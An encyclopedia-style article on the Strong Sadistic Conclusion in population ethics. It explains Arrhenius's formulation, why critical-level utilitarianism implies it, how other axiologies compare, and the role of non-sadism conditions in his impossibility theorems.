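# The Strong Sadistic Conclusion in Population Ethics

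## What does the Strong Sadistic Conclusion say?

The Strong Sadistic Conclusion is, roughly, the claim that however many people suffer, and however badly, there could be a population of people with lives worth living whose existence would be a worse outcome. Gustaf Arrhenius showed that it follows from a well-known theory in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He took this as a reason to reject the theory.

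### Welfare and the size of populations

Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, describes a choice between two futures. One has perhaps ten billion people per generation, most of whose lives are short, hard and only just worth living. The other has about one billion per generation, most of whom have long and very good lives. Large social decisions affect which future comes about, and therefore who will exist, so nobody can settle the choice by asking how to divide things among a fixed group of people, as questions about fair distribution usually do. Making the choice requires a population axiology, a theory that ranks possible populations as better, worse or equally good.

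Such a theory needs a notion of welfare, meaning how good a whole life is for the person who lives it, and a zero point for measuring it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, defines the zero point by comparison with a life that has no good or bad components. A life as good as that one has neutral welfare, a better life has positive welfare and a worse life has negative welfare. For a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, a life without either has neutral welfare. Other philosophers compare a life with nonexistence, or with a life that stays at a neutral level from moment to moment, as Thornley notes in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. Which actual lives have positive welfare also depends on one's theory of welfare. A hedonist would count a life of a few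 happy days as positive, while someone who thinks a good life requires more than happiness might not.

A life's contributive value is how much it adds to the value of a population, as distinct from how good it is for the person living it. Total utilitarianism, the simplest population axiology, treats the two as equal, so it ranks populations by their total welfare. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of one trillion, while two trillion people at welfare 1 have a total of two trillion, so the theory ranks the second population as better. More generally, for *n* people at any high level *h*, and for any low positive level *e*, a population of more than *nh/e* people at level *e* has a larger total.

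Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who made this result famous in 1984, called it the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* reproduces his wording, which concerns populations of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. Arrhenius omits the figure and states that for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, there is a better one with very low positive welfare. People in this larger population have lives barely worth living. They might have just enough ecstasy to outweigh their agonies, or they might work on an assembly line, eat potatoes and listen to Muzak.

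The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism, which avoids this result by subtracting a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before summing. Adding a life that is worth living but below that level therefore makes a population worse, which leads to the sadistic conclusions.

### The ordinary claim and the strong one

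The ordinary Sadistic Conclusion is that adding people with negative welfare to a background population can be better than adding people with positive welfare. The background population consists of people who exist and have the same welfare whichever group is added. Arrhenius's formal version uses three populations: *A*, whose members all have positive welfare; *B*, whose members all have negative welfare; and the background population *C*, which may be empty. A theory implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it ranks *B* together with *C* as better than *A* together with *C* for at least one such trio.

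Arrhenius (2000) gives an example for average utilitarianism, the theory that ranks populations by average welfare, in his Uppsala doctoral thesis, *Future Generations*. At the start, only one person exists, at welfare 11. Adding nine people at welfare 1 lowers the average to 2, while adding one person at −3 lowers it only to 4. So average utilitarianism favours adding the one person whose life is worse than neutral over adding nine people whose lives are worth living.

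Critical-level utilitarianism has this implication too, but on page 256 of the journal article Arrhenius derives something more from it. For any population of people who all have negative welfare, there is another "whose existence would be worse although all its members have positive welfare". This is the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Let *N* stand for any population, of any finite size, whose members all have negative welfare, let *P* stand for a population whose members all have positive welfare, and let ≺ mean "is worse than". Then the claim is:

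∀*N* ∃*P* (*P* ≺ *N*)

According to the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, for every *N* there is a *P* that is worse than *N*. *P* may depend on *N*, so a larger or more miserable *N* may require a larger *P*. A much stronger claim would be that a single population of people with positive welfare is worse than every possible *N*. Critical-level utilitarianism does not imply this, because any finite *P* has some finite value, and enough people in enough misery will have a lower value. The Strong Sadistic Conclusion also doesn't require every population of positive lives to be worse than *N*, only at least one.

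The Strong Sadistic Conclusion says that for every population of negative lives, some population of positive lives is worse. The Repugnant Conclusion has the same logical form, since it says that for every population of excellent lives, some population of poor but positive lives is better. The ordinary Sadistic Conclusion is less similar because it claims only that a case exists, not that something holds for every population of a given kind.

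The strong claim differs from the ordinary one in two ways. First, it is more general. The ordinary claim would be true if a theory implied, in a single case, that adding one person at −1 is better than adding a billion people at +1. The strong claim also covers a trillion people in lifelong torture, and any larger number in any worse condition. Second, the strong claim compares *N* and *P* as whole populations, whereas the ordinary claim allows other people to be present, and their presence may determine which addition is better.

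The Strong Sadistic Conclusion entails the ordinary one. Suppose a theory implies the strong version, and take any population *N* of negative lives, assuming such lives are possible. Some population *P* of positive lives is then worse than *N*. If the background population is empty, adding *N* is therefore better than adding *P*, which is an instance of the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion. This step relies on Arrhenius allowing the background to be empty. Anyone who holds that "adding" requires people who already exist would need a further premise.

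The converse fails. As the example with the person at 11 showed, average utilitarianism implies the ordinary claim, but it does not imply the strong one. It never ranks a *P* below an *N*, because a population of only positive lives has a positive average and a population of only negative lives has a negative one.

Average utilitarianism can give sadistic verdicts even when the suffering is severe. Suppose the background population is 30,000 people at welfare 10. Adding 1,000 people at −100 brings the average to about 6.5, while adding 60,000 people at 1 brings it to 4, so average utilitarianism ranks adding the sufferers as better. Arrhenius proves the general result: for any population with negative welfare, there is some background against which average utilitarianism ranks adding it as better than adding some population with positive welfare. The Weak Non-Sadism Condition, a premise in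 his later impossibility theorems, rules out this pattern. The strong claim therefore differs from this result in more than its generality. Average utilitarianism's verdict depends on the background, and without the 30,000 people it reverses, because an average of 1 is better than an average of −100. Critical-level utilitarianism's sadistic verdicts do not depend on the background.

Paraphrasing the strong claim loosely, as the claim that adding bad lives "can be" better than adding enough good ones, leaves this out. Average utilitarianism fits that description but does not imply the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. The paraphrase also makes the objection easier to dismiss. The philosopher Erik Carlson, whom Arrhenius quotes in the thesis, compares two ways of enlarging a big population of people with a very high quality of life. One adds an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth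 living, and the other adds a single person just below zero. Carlson finds it not unreasonable to rank the first result as worse, since the vast majority there have poor lives, while in the second almost everyone is very well off and there is no great unhappiness. Arrhenius suspects that this reasoning relies on a tendency to think of lives barely worth living as bad for the people who live them. Even if Carlson is right, his case adds only one slightly unhappy person to a population that is very well off. Neither condition holds for the strong claim, where *N* can be as large and as wretched as one likes and nobody in it is flourishing.

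### The names

The labels in this literature are inconsistent, so readers can't rely on them alone to identify a claim. In his thesis, from the same year as the article, Arrhenius calls essentially the same claim the "Very Sadistic Conclusion". He refers there to lives rather than people and adds "other things being equal", but the order of the quantifiers is the same, and he remarks that the result holds "irrespective of how much people suffer and of how many they are".

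Economists have mostly used the name "Very Sadistic Conclusion". Asheim and Zuber (2014) use it in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* and report that their labels follow Arrhenius's forthcoming book, which suggests that he had kept the name from his thesis in the manuscript. Their formal definition is broader than their verbal one. It requires that for every population, however happy, there is a worse one in which everyone has the same positive welfare. The difference matters little in practice. If every population is better than some population of negative lives, and "better than" is transitive (whenever *X* is better than *Y* and *Y* is better than *Z*, *X* is better than *Z*), then the narrower claim implies at least that for every population, some population of positive lives is worse.

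A draft of the book, Arrhenius's *Population ethics* (2009), had the subtitle "the challenge of future generations". Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, still listed the book as forthcoming and still referred to the "very sadistic conclusion". The book still seems to be unpublished. *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, which Arrhenius, Bykvist and Campbell (2022) edited, is a separate collection of papers.

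Philosophers often omit the word "strong". Thornley cites page 256 of Arrhenius's article, where the strong claim appears, but calls it simply the "Sadistic Conclusion" and words it in terms of "awful" lives: for any population of awful lives, there is a worse population in which everyone's life is good for them. "Awful" is narrower than "negative", though again not by much. Any sensible axiology ranks a population of awful lives as worse than a population of the same size whose lives are mildly bad, so whatever is worse than the first is also worse than the second. The 2009 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Arrhenius co-wrote, uses the same name for another claim, that for any number of lives with any negative welfare, there are situations in which adding them would be better than adding some number of positive lives. This claim, which fits the example with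 30,000 people in the background, is stronger than the ordinary claim and weaker than the strong one.

A "weak" sadistic conclusion is not just a milder version of the strong one. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) contains a condition named "Strong Avoidance of the Weak Sadistic Conclusion", where "strong" describes the avoidance. The condition requires that if one group of people is better than another when each is considered by itself, then adding the better group to any population is better than adding the other. The ranking of the two additions therefore doesn't depend on who else exists.

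The word "sadistic" describes a ranking of outcomes and doesn't imply that anyone enjoys other people's pain. An outcome can also rank as better than another without being good. Critical-level utilitarianism, for example, counts each negative life as making a population worse, and it ranks both *N* and the *P* that is worse than *N* below a world with nobody in it. In a post on the blog Practical Ethics, Stuart Armstrong says he planned a heroic defence of the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion but decided that it was "practically void of content". That judgement would be too hasty for the strong claim, which commits a theory to a ranking for every population of negative lives.

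Someone could also accept that *N* is better than *P* without accepting a duty to bring about *N*. They could hold that it is wrong to create people who will suffer, whatever the alternative, because a person's obligations may depend on more than the value of outcomes. In the thesis, Arrhenius treats the two questions separately and formulates a normative version of the principle against sadism. He notes that Carlson has doubts about the principle as a claim about which populations are better, but seems to find it more convincing as a claim about what people ought to do.

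## Why do critical-level theories imply it, and which theories do not?

Critical-level utilitarianism gives a life a contributive value of *u* − *k*, where *u* is the person's welfare and *k* is the critical level. The value of a population *X* with *n* members is the sum of these differences:

CLU(*X*) = (*u*₁ − *k*) + (*u*₂ − *k*) + … + (*u*ₙ − *k*)

An empty population has a value of 0. If *k* is 0, the theory is total utilitarianism.

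A positive *k* blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, but so does average utilitarianism, so the case for critical levels needs a further argument. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) appeal to a requirement they call existence independence, under which the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on people who exist and are equally well off in both.

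They illustrate it with a parent who can either spend resources on a disabled child or have a second child and spend them on that one. In the first case, the parent has welfare 6 and the child 5. In the second, the parent has 6, the disabled child 0 and the new child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is dead. If Euclid's welfare was 4, the averages are 5 and 4, and average utilitarianism favours helping the existing child. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, and the theory favours having another. It is hard to see why the parent should need to know how Euclid's life went. Critical-level utilitarianism with *k* = 2 gives the family values of 7 and 6, and Euclid adds the same amount to each, so it favours helping the existing child whatever his welfare was.

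Existence independence also explains why the critical level is fixed. Suppose that adding someone at level *c* leaves one population exactly as good as before. The original members are equally well off either way, so they can't affect the comparison, and adding someone at *c* must leave every other population as good as before too. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given a few basic conditions, only critical-level theories (including versions that transform welfare before summing it) satisfy existence independence. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion then requires a positive critical level. The theory's sadistic implications therefore follow from two requirements that each look reasonable, so a different formula that met both would not avoid them.

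### The derivation

Arrhenius starts with the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion, using a population of one person far above the critical level *k*. Adding *n* people whose positive welfare is *a* units below *k* changes the value by −*na*, and adding *m* people whose negative welfare is *b* units below *k* changes it by −*mb*. If *na* is greater than *mb*, adding the people with negative welfare is better. The original person contributes the same amount in both cases, so removing that person doesn't change the comparison. Since nothing limits *n*, *na* can exceed *mb* however large *m* and *b* are, which gives the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

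For example, let *k* be 10 and consider a million people at −100. Each counts for −110, so their total value is −110 million. People at welfare 9 count for −1 each, so a population of 110,000,001 of them is worse than the million people at −100.

In general, *m* people at −*y* have a value of −*m*(*y* + *k*), and *n* people at a positive level *x* below *k* have a value of −*n*(*k* − *x*). The people at *x* are the worse population if

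*n* > *m*(*y* + *k*)/(*k* − *x*)

The right-hand side is finite for every *m* and *y*, so some *n* is always large enough. If the people with negative welfare are not equally badly off, −*y* can stand for their average welfare, because the sum depends only on their number and average welfare. Blackorby and colleagues give a smaller example with *k* = 30, where one person at −30 has a value of −60 and four people at 10 have a value of −80. The formula gives a threshold of 3, so three people at 10 would have the same value as one at −30, and adding a fourth makes the value lower.

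The fraction (*y* + *k*)/(*k* − *x*) equals 1 + (*x* + *y*)/(*k* − *x*). It is always greater than 1, so the population of positive lives must be larger. But the fraction falls towards 1 as *k* rises, as the following figures show for a million people at −100 and a worse population at 9.

| Critical level | Value of a life at −100 | Value of a life at 9 | Smallest population at 9 that is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
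| 10 | −110 | −1 | 110,000,001 |
| 20 | −120 | −11 | 10,909,091 |
| 100 | −200 | −91 | 2,197,803 |
| 1,000 | −1,100 | −991 | 1,109,990 |

When the critical level is very high, lives barely worth living and lives of terrible suffering are both so far below it that the difference between them hardly matters. This is a problem for anyone who wants a high critical level so that only very good lives improve a population. A low critical level doesn't remove the problem. With a critical level of *k* = 0.1, a population of people at 0.05 is worse than a population of people at −100 if it has more than 2,002 times as many people.

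In his thesis, Arrhenius observes that critical-level utilitarianism gives less relative weight to negative welfare than total utilitarianism does. A life at −100 is a hundred times as bad as a life at −1 under total utilitarianism, but only ten times as bad under critical-level utilitarianism with *k* = 10, where the two lives have values of −110 and −11.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that adding a life at some positive welfare level makes a population worse, that it does so by the same amount whoever else exists, and that these amounts add up without limit.

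The argument requires a positive welfare level at which adding lives has negative value. Total utilitarianism has no such level. Whatever the background population, adding people with positive welfare raises the total and adding people with negative welfare lowers it, so the theory avoids even the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion. It does, however, imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley points out that if welfare comes in discrete steps, the critical level could be the lowest positive step, with no level between it and neutral. The Strong Sadistic Conclusion would then not follow, but it would still follow that any population of awful lives is better than some population of neutral ones. That claim is only slightly weaker, and such a low critical level would also do little to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

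A theory can let a life's value depend on who else exists and still imply the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues discuss theories in which the critical level varies with population size. Suppose it is 0 for the first two people and 30 for everyone after them. One person at −30 then has a value of −30, while five people at 10 have a value of 50 − 90 = −40, which is worse. Blackorby and colleagues prove that every theory of this type that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

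Whether a theory implies the Strong Sadistic Conclusion depends on whether its sum has a limit. Asheim and Zuber trace both this conclusion and the Repugnant Conclusion to the "unbounded importance" of adding people at a given level. If every extra life at a given level below the critical level subtracts the same amount, the sum has no lower limit, so a theory with a limit has to count further lives at that level for less. Their own theory, rank-discounted utilitarianism, ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. Suppose the critical-level parameter is 10 and the weights are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which never add up to more than 9. However many people there are at welfare 9, their value never falls below −9, and even lives just above zero cannot bring it below −90. A single person at −100 has a value of 0.9 × −110, or −99. No population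 of positive lives has a value that low, so this theory does not imply the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

The ordinary Sadistic Conclusion still follows, at least with these numbers. One person at −1 has a value of −9.9 and two people at 1 have a value of about −15.4, so if no one else exists, it is better to add the person with negative welfare. Rank discounting prevents any number of lives with low positive welfare from being worse than a life of great misery, but it does not prevent them from being worse than a life that is only slightly bad.

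A prioritarian version of critical-level utilitarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, still implies the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. This version sums *g*(*u*) − *g*(*k*), where *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. Arrhenius notes that this makes no difference to his argument, and Thornley says the same of his. A life at a positive level below *k* still has a fixed negative value, and the threshold becomes *m*[*g*(*k*) − *g*(−*y*)]/[*g*(*k*) − *g*(*x*)], which is finite. Suppose, as a simple case, that each unit of welfare below zero counts ten times as much as a unit above zero. With *k* = 10, a life at −100 then has a value of −1,010, and a million such lives are better than 1,010,000,001 lives at 9. The extra weight only raises the number of lives needed, in this case about ninefold.

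Giving priority to the worse off avoids the Strong Sadistic Conclusion only if that priority is unlimited. The maximin principle, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, always ranks a population of positive lives above a population of negative ones. But it also allows a slight gain for one badly off person to outweigh large losses for any number of others.

### Average utilitarianism and Ng's theory

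Theory X′, proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, is a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. It multiplies a population's average welfare by a function of its size, *f*(*n*) = 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹, where *r* is between 0 and 1. With *r* = 0.9, the function is 1 for one person and 1.9 for two, and it approaches 10 as the population grows. The theory is therefore close to total utilitarianism for small populations and to average utilitarianism for very large ones. Average utilitarianism has the same form, with *f*(*n*) = 1 for every *n*.

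Ng's theory avoids the Strong Sadistic Conclusion for the same reason as average utilitarianism. It multiplies average welfare by *f*(*n*), which is always positive, so a population's value has the same sign as its average. A population *P* of positive lives therefore has positive value and a population *N* of negative lives has negative value, whatever their sizes.

A theory avoids the strong conclusion if it implies that at least one population of negative lives is at least as bad as every population of positive lives. These theories go further, implying that every population of negative lives is worse than every population of positive lives.

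As with average utilitarianism, the ranking can reverse when other people are present. Arrhenius gives an example for Ng's theory with *r* = 0.9. Start with one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives an average of 34 and a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives an average of 49.5 and a value of about 94. Under Ng's theory, it is therefore better to add the person with negative welfare. Without the person at 100, the values would be 1.9 and −1, so it would be better to add the two people at 1.

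A different choice of *f* would not help. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2022) explains that theories of this kind avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if *f* has an upper limit, and that all theories with such a limit imply the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion.

Another problem with averaging, which critical-level utilitarianism with a positive *k* avoids, is that adding a miserable life can make a population better. Arrhenius cites a case of Parfit's in which most people have lives much worse than nothing, and the tyrants who torment them would make any new children suffer slightly less. Having the children raises the average, so it is better according to average utilitarianism. Ng's theory can have the same implication. With *r* = 0.9, a population of one person at −10 has a value of −10, and adding a second person at −0.1 raises it to about −9.6.

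Consider the family of theories that rank populations by multiplying a function of population size by the amount by which average welfare, perhaps after a transformation, exceeds a fixed level. It includes total, average and critical-level utilitarianism, as well as Ng's theory. Asheim and Zuber prove that if a theory in this family says that adding a life with negative welfare always makes a population worse, it implies either the Repugnant Conclusion or the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. A theory in the family that avoids both must therefore sometimes count adding such a life as an improvement, which seems at least as suspect as either conclusion.

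### Sider's principle GV

The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed a theory, principle GV, that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and both sadistic conclusions. It puts people with positive or neutral welfare in one list, from best off to worst off, and people with negative welfare in another, from worst off to best off. In each list, the first person's welfare counts in full, the second's is multiplied by *r*, the third's by *r*², and so on, where *r* is between 0 and 1. The population's value is the sum of these weighted welfare levels across both lists.

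Adding someone with positive welfare always increases this sum. The new person pushes everyone below them down one place, but each existing place in the list then holds someone at least as well off as before, and the sum gains a positive term at the end. By the same reasoning, adding someone with negative welfare always lowers the sum. Any addition of positive lives is therefore better than any addition of negative ones, whoever else exists.

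Principle GV has a different problem, which is that it can rank one population above another that has more total welfare and distributes it more equally. With *r* = 0.9, two people at 10 have a value of 19, while one person at 11.9 and another at 8 have a value of 19.1. Because of results like this, Sider himself does not accept the theory.

Arrhenius adds an objection, inspired by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, that bears more directly on sadism. Principle GV never prefers negative lives to positive ones, but it can let one barely good life outweigh a billion terrible ones. In a world of 100 people, all at −100, with *r* = 0.9, it discounts further lives at −100 so heavily that any number of them would lower the value by less than 0.03 in total. A person added at welfare 1 would be the only one with positive welfare, so that life would not be discounted and would raise the value by 1.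 Principle GV therefore implies that adding this person together with a billion more people at −100 is better than adding nobody.

### Fehige's antifrustrationism

The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that frustrated preferences make an outcome worse, but that having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference at all. Adding a person can therefore never make a population better, and it makes the population worse if the person has even one frustrated preference. Arrhenius considers this view similar to a critical-level theory with the highest possible critical level, which suggests that it implies the Strong Sadistic Conclusion very easily.

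Fehige's theory does not imply the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, because it does not add up frustrations. In Arrhenius's repaired version, which can compare different people, one population is better than another if their members can be matched so that everyone in the first is at least as well off as their match and someone is better off. People left without a match are compared with their own nonexistence, which counts as complete satisfaction. Suppose one population has ten people in torment, and another has eleven people who live blissful lives but each have one frustrated preference. Ten of the blissful people are better off than the ten in torment, but the eleventh is worse off than someone who does not exist. Neither population can be matched with the other so that all its members are at least as well off as their matches. The theory therefore does not rank the two populations.

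Antifrustrationism therefore implies neither the sadistic conclusions nor their denials. This is a poor way to avoid them, since a theory about frustration ought to have implications for torment and bliss. The simplest way to fill the gap is to count frustrated preferences, but this would bring back the strong conclusion, because a million people with a hundred frustrations each would be better than 100,000,001 people with one each, however happy the larger group was otherwise.

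Arrhenius also considers a bleaker reading of Fehige, on which no life has positive welfare and the best possible lives are neutral. The Repugnant Conclusion would then be trivially true, because no population could have very high welfare. The Strong Sadistic Conclusion would be false, because it requires that a population of lives with positive welfare be possible.

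## What part does it play in Arrhenius's impossibility theorems?

An impossibility theorem in population ethics proves that no population axiology can meet every condition on a list, even though each condition looks reasonable by itself. Arrhenius presents one such theorem in the article that introduced the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. The theorem requires theories to avoid the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion, and its proof does not use the strong one, which appears earlier in the article as an objection to critical-level utilitarianism.

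### The theorem of 2000

Earlier paradoxes relied on the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. By this principle, a population of people with excellent lives does not become worse when a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living are added. Another population, the same size as the enlarged one, could have equal welfare for everyone and a slightly higher average, though still a very low one. If this equal population is better than the enlarged one, and any two populations can be compared, then a population of barely good lives is better than the original population of excellent lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

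Many philosophers and economists escape this argument by denying the Mere Addition Principle. Arrhenius reports that Parfit himself rejected it for cases where the added people have very low positive welfare. Arrhenius therefore dropped the principle and proved that a contradiction remains without it. His six conditions are:

- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone in *A* is better off than everyone in *B*, *A* is better.
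- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still.
- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority:** for some number *n*, adding *n* people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
- **No Repugnant Conclusion:** for at least one population with very high welfare, no population with very low positive welfare is better.
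- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** a perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
- **No Sadistic Conclusion:** adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare.

Total utilitarianism violates the condition against the Repugnant Conclusion. Average utilitarianism, Ng's theory and critical-level utilitarianism violate the one against the Sadistic Conclusion, and Sider's principle GV violates the one against the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. Maximin violates only Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, because under it no number of excellent lives can make up for a single slightly bad one.

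The proof uses non-sadism once. It starts with a large group of people who have excellent lives, and compares adding one person with slightly negative welfare to adding an enormous number of people with very low positive welfare. If a theory avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, the enormous addition is at least as good as adding the one person. Arrhenius makes the enormous addition so large that the average welfare of the resulting population falls below another very low positive level. A population in which everyone is at that level is then at least as good as this unequal one, and so at least as good as the excellent lives plus the one unhappy person. The other conditions contradict this by implying that the equal population is worse than the excellent lives plus the one unhappy person.

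Nobody in this step suffers much and a great many people flourish, so a theory can avoid the Strong Sadistic Conclusion and still reject the step, as average utilitarianism does.

### Carlson's objection and the weaker premise

Erik Carlson's objection, published in 1998, concerns this comparison between one slightly unhappy person and a vast number of people with barely good lives. Arrhenius's suspicion that people mistake barely good lives for bad ones might explain why some share Carlson's intuition, but it does not address his point that most people in the larger population would have poor lives. Someone can agree that those lives are good for the people living them and still care about how well off most of a population is. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion is likely to sympathize somewhat with this.

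The Weak Non-Sadism Condition avoids the dispute. It requires only that, for some negative welfare level and some number of lives at that level, adding those lives is never better than adding any number of people with positive welfare. The level can be as low and the number as large as one likes, so a defender could choose a trillion people in lifelong torture, and Carlson's one slightly unhappy person is no counterexample. The ordinary condition implies the weak one, because if adding negative lives is never better than adding positive ones, any number of lives at any negative level satisfies the weak condition. *Reconstructing Arrhenius*, a restatement of six of his theorems, also notes this implication.

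Arrhenius (2009), in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, proved a theorem with this weaker premise. He published a revised and expanded version as *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). Its five conditions are:

- **Egalitarian Dominance:** a perfectly equal population is better than a population of the same size in which everyone is worse off.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** raising enough people from very low positive welfare to very high welfare is at least as good as a slight gain for one person, however badly off.
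- **Non-Elitism:** gains for enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one better-off person.
- **Weak Non-Sadism:** the condition just described.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives, and some number of very bad lives, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the very bad ones together with any number of barely good ones.

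Weak Quality Addition replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, a conclusion some philosophers accept. This condition rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a population of excellent lives can be worse than one that combines terrible lives with enough barely good ones. Total utilitarianism implies this too, however many people have terrible lives and however much they suffer.

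The proof first fixes a group *E* that satisfies Weak Non-Sadism, which might be a million people at −100. It then chooses a group of people with excellent lives, large enough to compensate for *E* under General Non-Extreme Priority. By Weak Non-Sadism, adding a huge number of barely good lives to the excellent ones is at least as good as adding *E*. By Non-Elitism, a population of the same total size in which nobody has more than a barely good life is at least as good as the excellent and barely good lives together. This population is therefore at least as good as the excellent lives together with *E*, but the other three conditions imply that it is worse.

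Here too, the proof applies the non-sadism premise to people added alongside others with excellent lives. It never compares *E* alone with a population of barely good lives, so avoiding the Strong Sadistic Conclusion would not be enough to support this step.

The new theorem also assumes less about the ranking. The 2000 proof assumes that one can compare any two populations, and Arrhenius concedes that it fails without this assumption. The 2011 conditions require only that particular additions be "at least as good as" others, so the proof works for incomplete rankings. It does assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, but Arrhenius argues that giving up transitivity does not really avoid the problem. His versions of the theorems about what people ought to choose do not assume transitivity, and in them the contradiction becomes a situation in which every available action is wrong.

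### How the strong claim relates to Weak Non-Sadism

Let *N* be some number of people at a single negative level, *P* any number of people at a single positive level, and *C* any background population. Weak Non-Sadism then has the form:

∃*N* ∀*P* ∀*C* (*P* ∪ *C* is at least as good as *N* ∪ *C*)

Weak Non-Sadism fails if, for every *N*, there are some *P* and *C* for which the comparison does not hold. The Strong Sadistic Conclusion gives such a case for every *N*, with *C* empty. Arrhenius allows *C* to be empty, since his exact condition covers any population *C*, he defines a population as a finite set of lives, and his proofs treat the empty set as a population. Any theory that implies the Strong Sadistic Conclusion therefore violates Weak Non-Sadism.

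The exact condition gives everyone in *P* the same welfare, while the Strong Sadistic Conclusion allows their welfare to vary. This difference does not matter if lowering everyone in *P* to the level of its worst-off member does not make *P* better. Critical-level utilitarianism does not need this assumption, because it implies sadistic verdicts for populations in which everyone has the same positive welfare.

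The converse fails because of the background. As the example with 30,000 people at 10 showed, average utilitarianism can prefer adding people in misery to adding people with barely good lives. This can happen however large or miserable the group is. If *m* people at −*y* join *b* people at *h*, the average stays above 1 whenever

*b*(*h* − 1) > *m*(*y* + 1)

If *h* is above 1, this is true for a large enough *b*. Adding enough people at welfare level 1 instead brings the average arbitrarily close to 1, and so below the average with the sufferers. But without a background population, average utilitarianism never has sadistic implications.

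Rank-discounted utilitarianism can also violate Weak Non-Sadism without implying the strong claim. Take the version with a critical level of 10 and weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and suppose one person exists, at welfare 100. Adding someone at −100 gives a total value of 0.9 × (−110) + 0.81 × 90 = −26.1. Adding a hundred people at 1 instead gives about −81, so adding the person at −100 is better. If welfare has no upper limit, a sufficiently happy existing person produces the same result for any *N*.

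For some theories, though, the two failures coincide. Suppose a theory can compare any two populations and satisfies existence independence, so that people who are equally well off in both populations never affect the ranking. If it violates Weak Non-Sadism, then for every *N* there are some *P* and *C* such that *P* ∪ *C* is worse than *N* ∪ *C*. Removing *C* leaves the ranking unchanged, so *P* is worse than *N*.

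This covers every group whose members are equally badly off. Lowering everyone in an unequal group to the level of its worst-off member does not make the group better, by a simple dominance assumption, so a *P* worse than the levelled group is also worse than the original. The theory therefore implies the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. A critical-level utilitarian who rejects Weak Non-Sadism cannot claim that this is a milder commitment than accepting the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

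### Non-sadism without Mere Addition

Arrhenius replaced the Mere Addition Principle because many people deny it, but his replacement may be less independent of it than it seems. In *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, Franz and Spears (2020) prove that the two requirements are equivalent for all the rankings of populations of different sizes that they call plausible. Earlier results covered only theories that rank populations of the same size by total welfare. Franz and Spears also cover theories in which a person's weight depends on their rank, such as rank-discounted utilitarianism.

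The Mere Addition Principle is closely linked to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose a theory can compare any two populations and implies that adding people with negative welfare always makes a population worse. If the theory also satisfies the Mere Addition Principle, adding people with positive welfare leaves the population at least as good, so adding people with negative welfare instead cannot be better. Conversely, if adding some people with positive welfare makes a population worse, and enough such additions can lower its value by more than adding one person with slightly negative welfare would, the Sadistic Conclusion follows. This happens in critical-level utilitarianism.

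The equivalence would be false without the restriction to plausible rankings. Under maximin, adding someone at welfare level 1 to a population at level 100 makes it worse, which violates the Mere Addition Principle, but maximin does not imply the Sadistic Conclusion. However many people are added at level 1, the worst-off person is still at 1, so the result is never worse than adding someone below zero. A theory that denies Mere Addition and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion must have some unusual feature of this kind.

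The equivalence does not extend to the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Average utilitarianism violates the Mere Addition Principle but does not imply this conclusion. One can therefore reject the principle and still hold that some populations of negative lives are no better than any population of positive lives.

### The Additive Impossibility Result

The philosopher Tomi Francis bases a theorem on this possibility in *Repugnance without Mere Addition*, published in the November 2026 issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. Francis first argues that even Weak Non-Sadism becomes less compelling once someone denies Mere Addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

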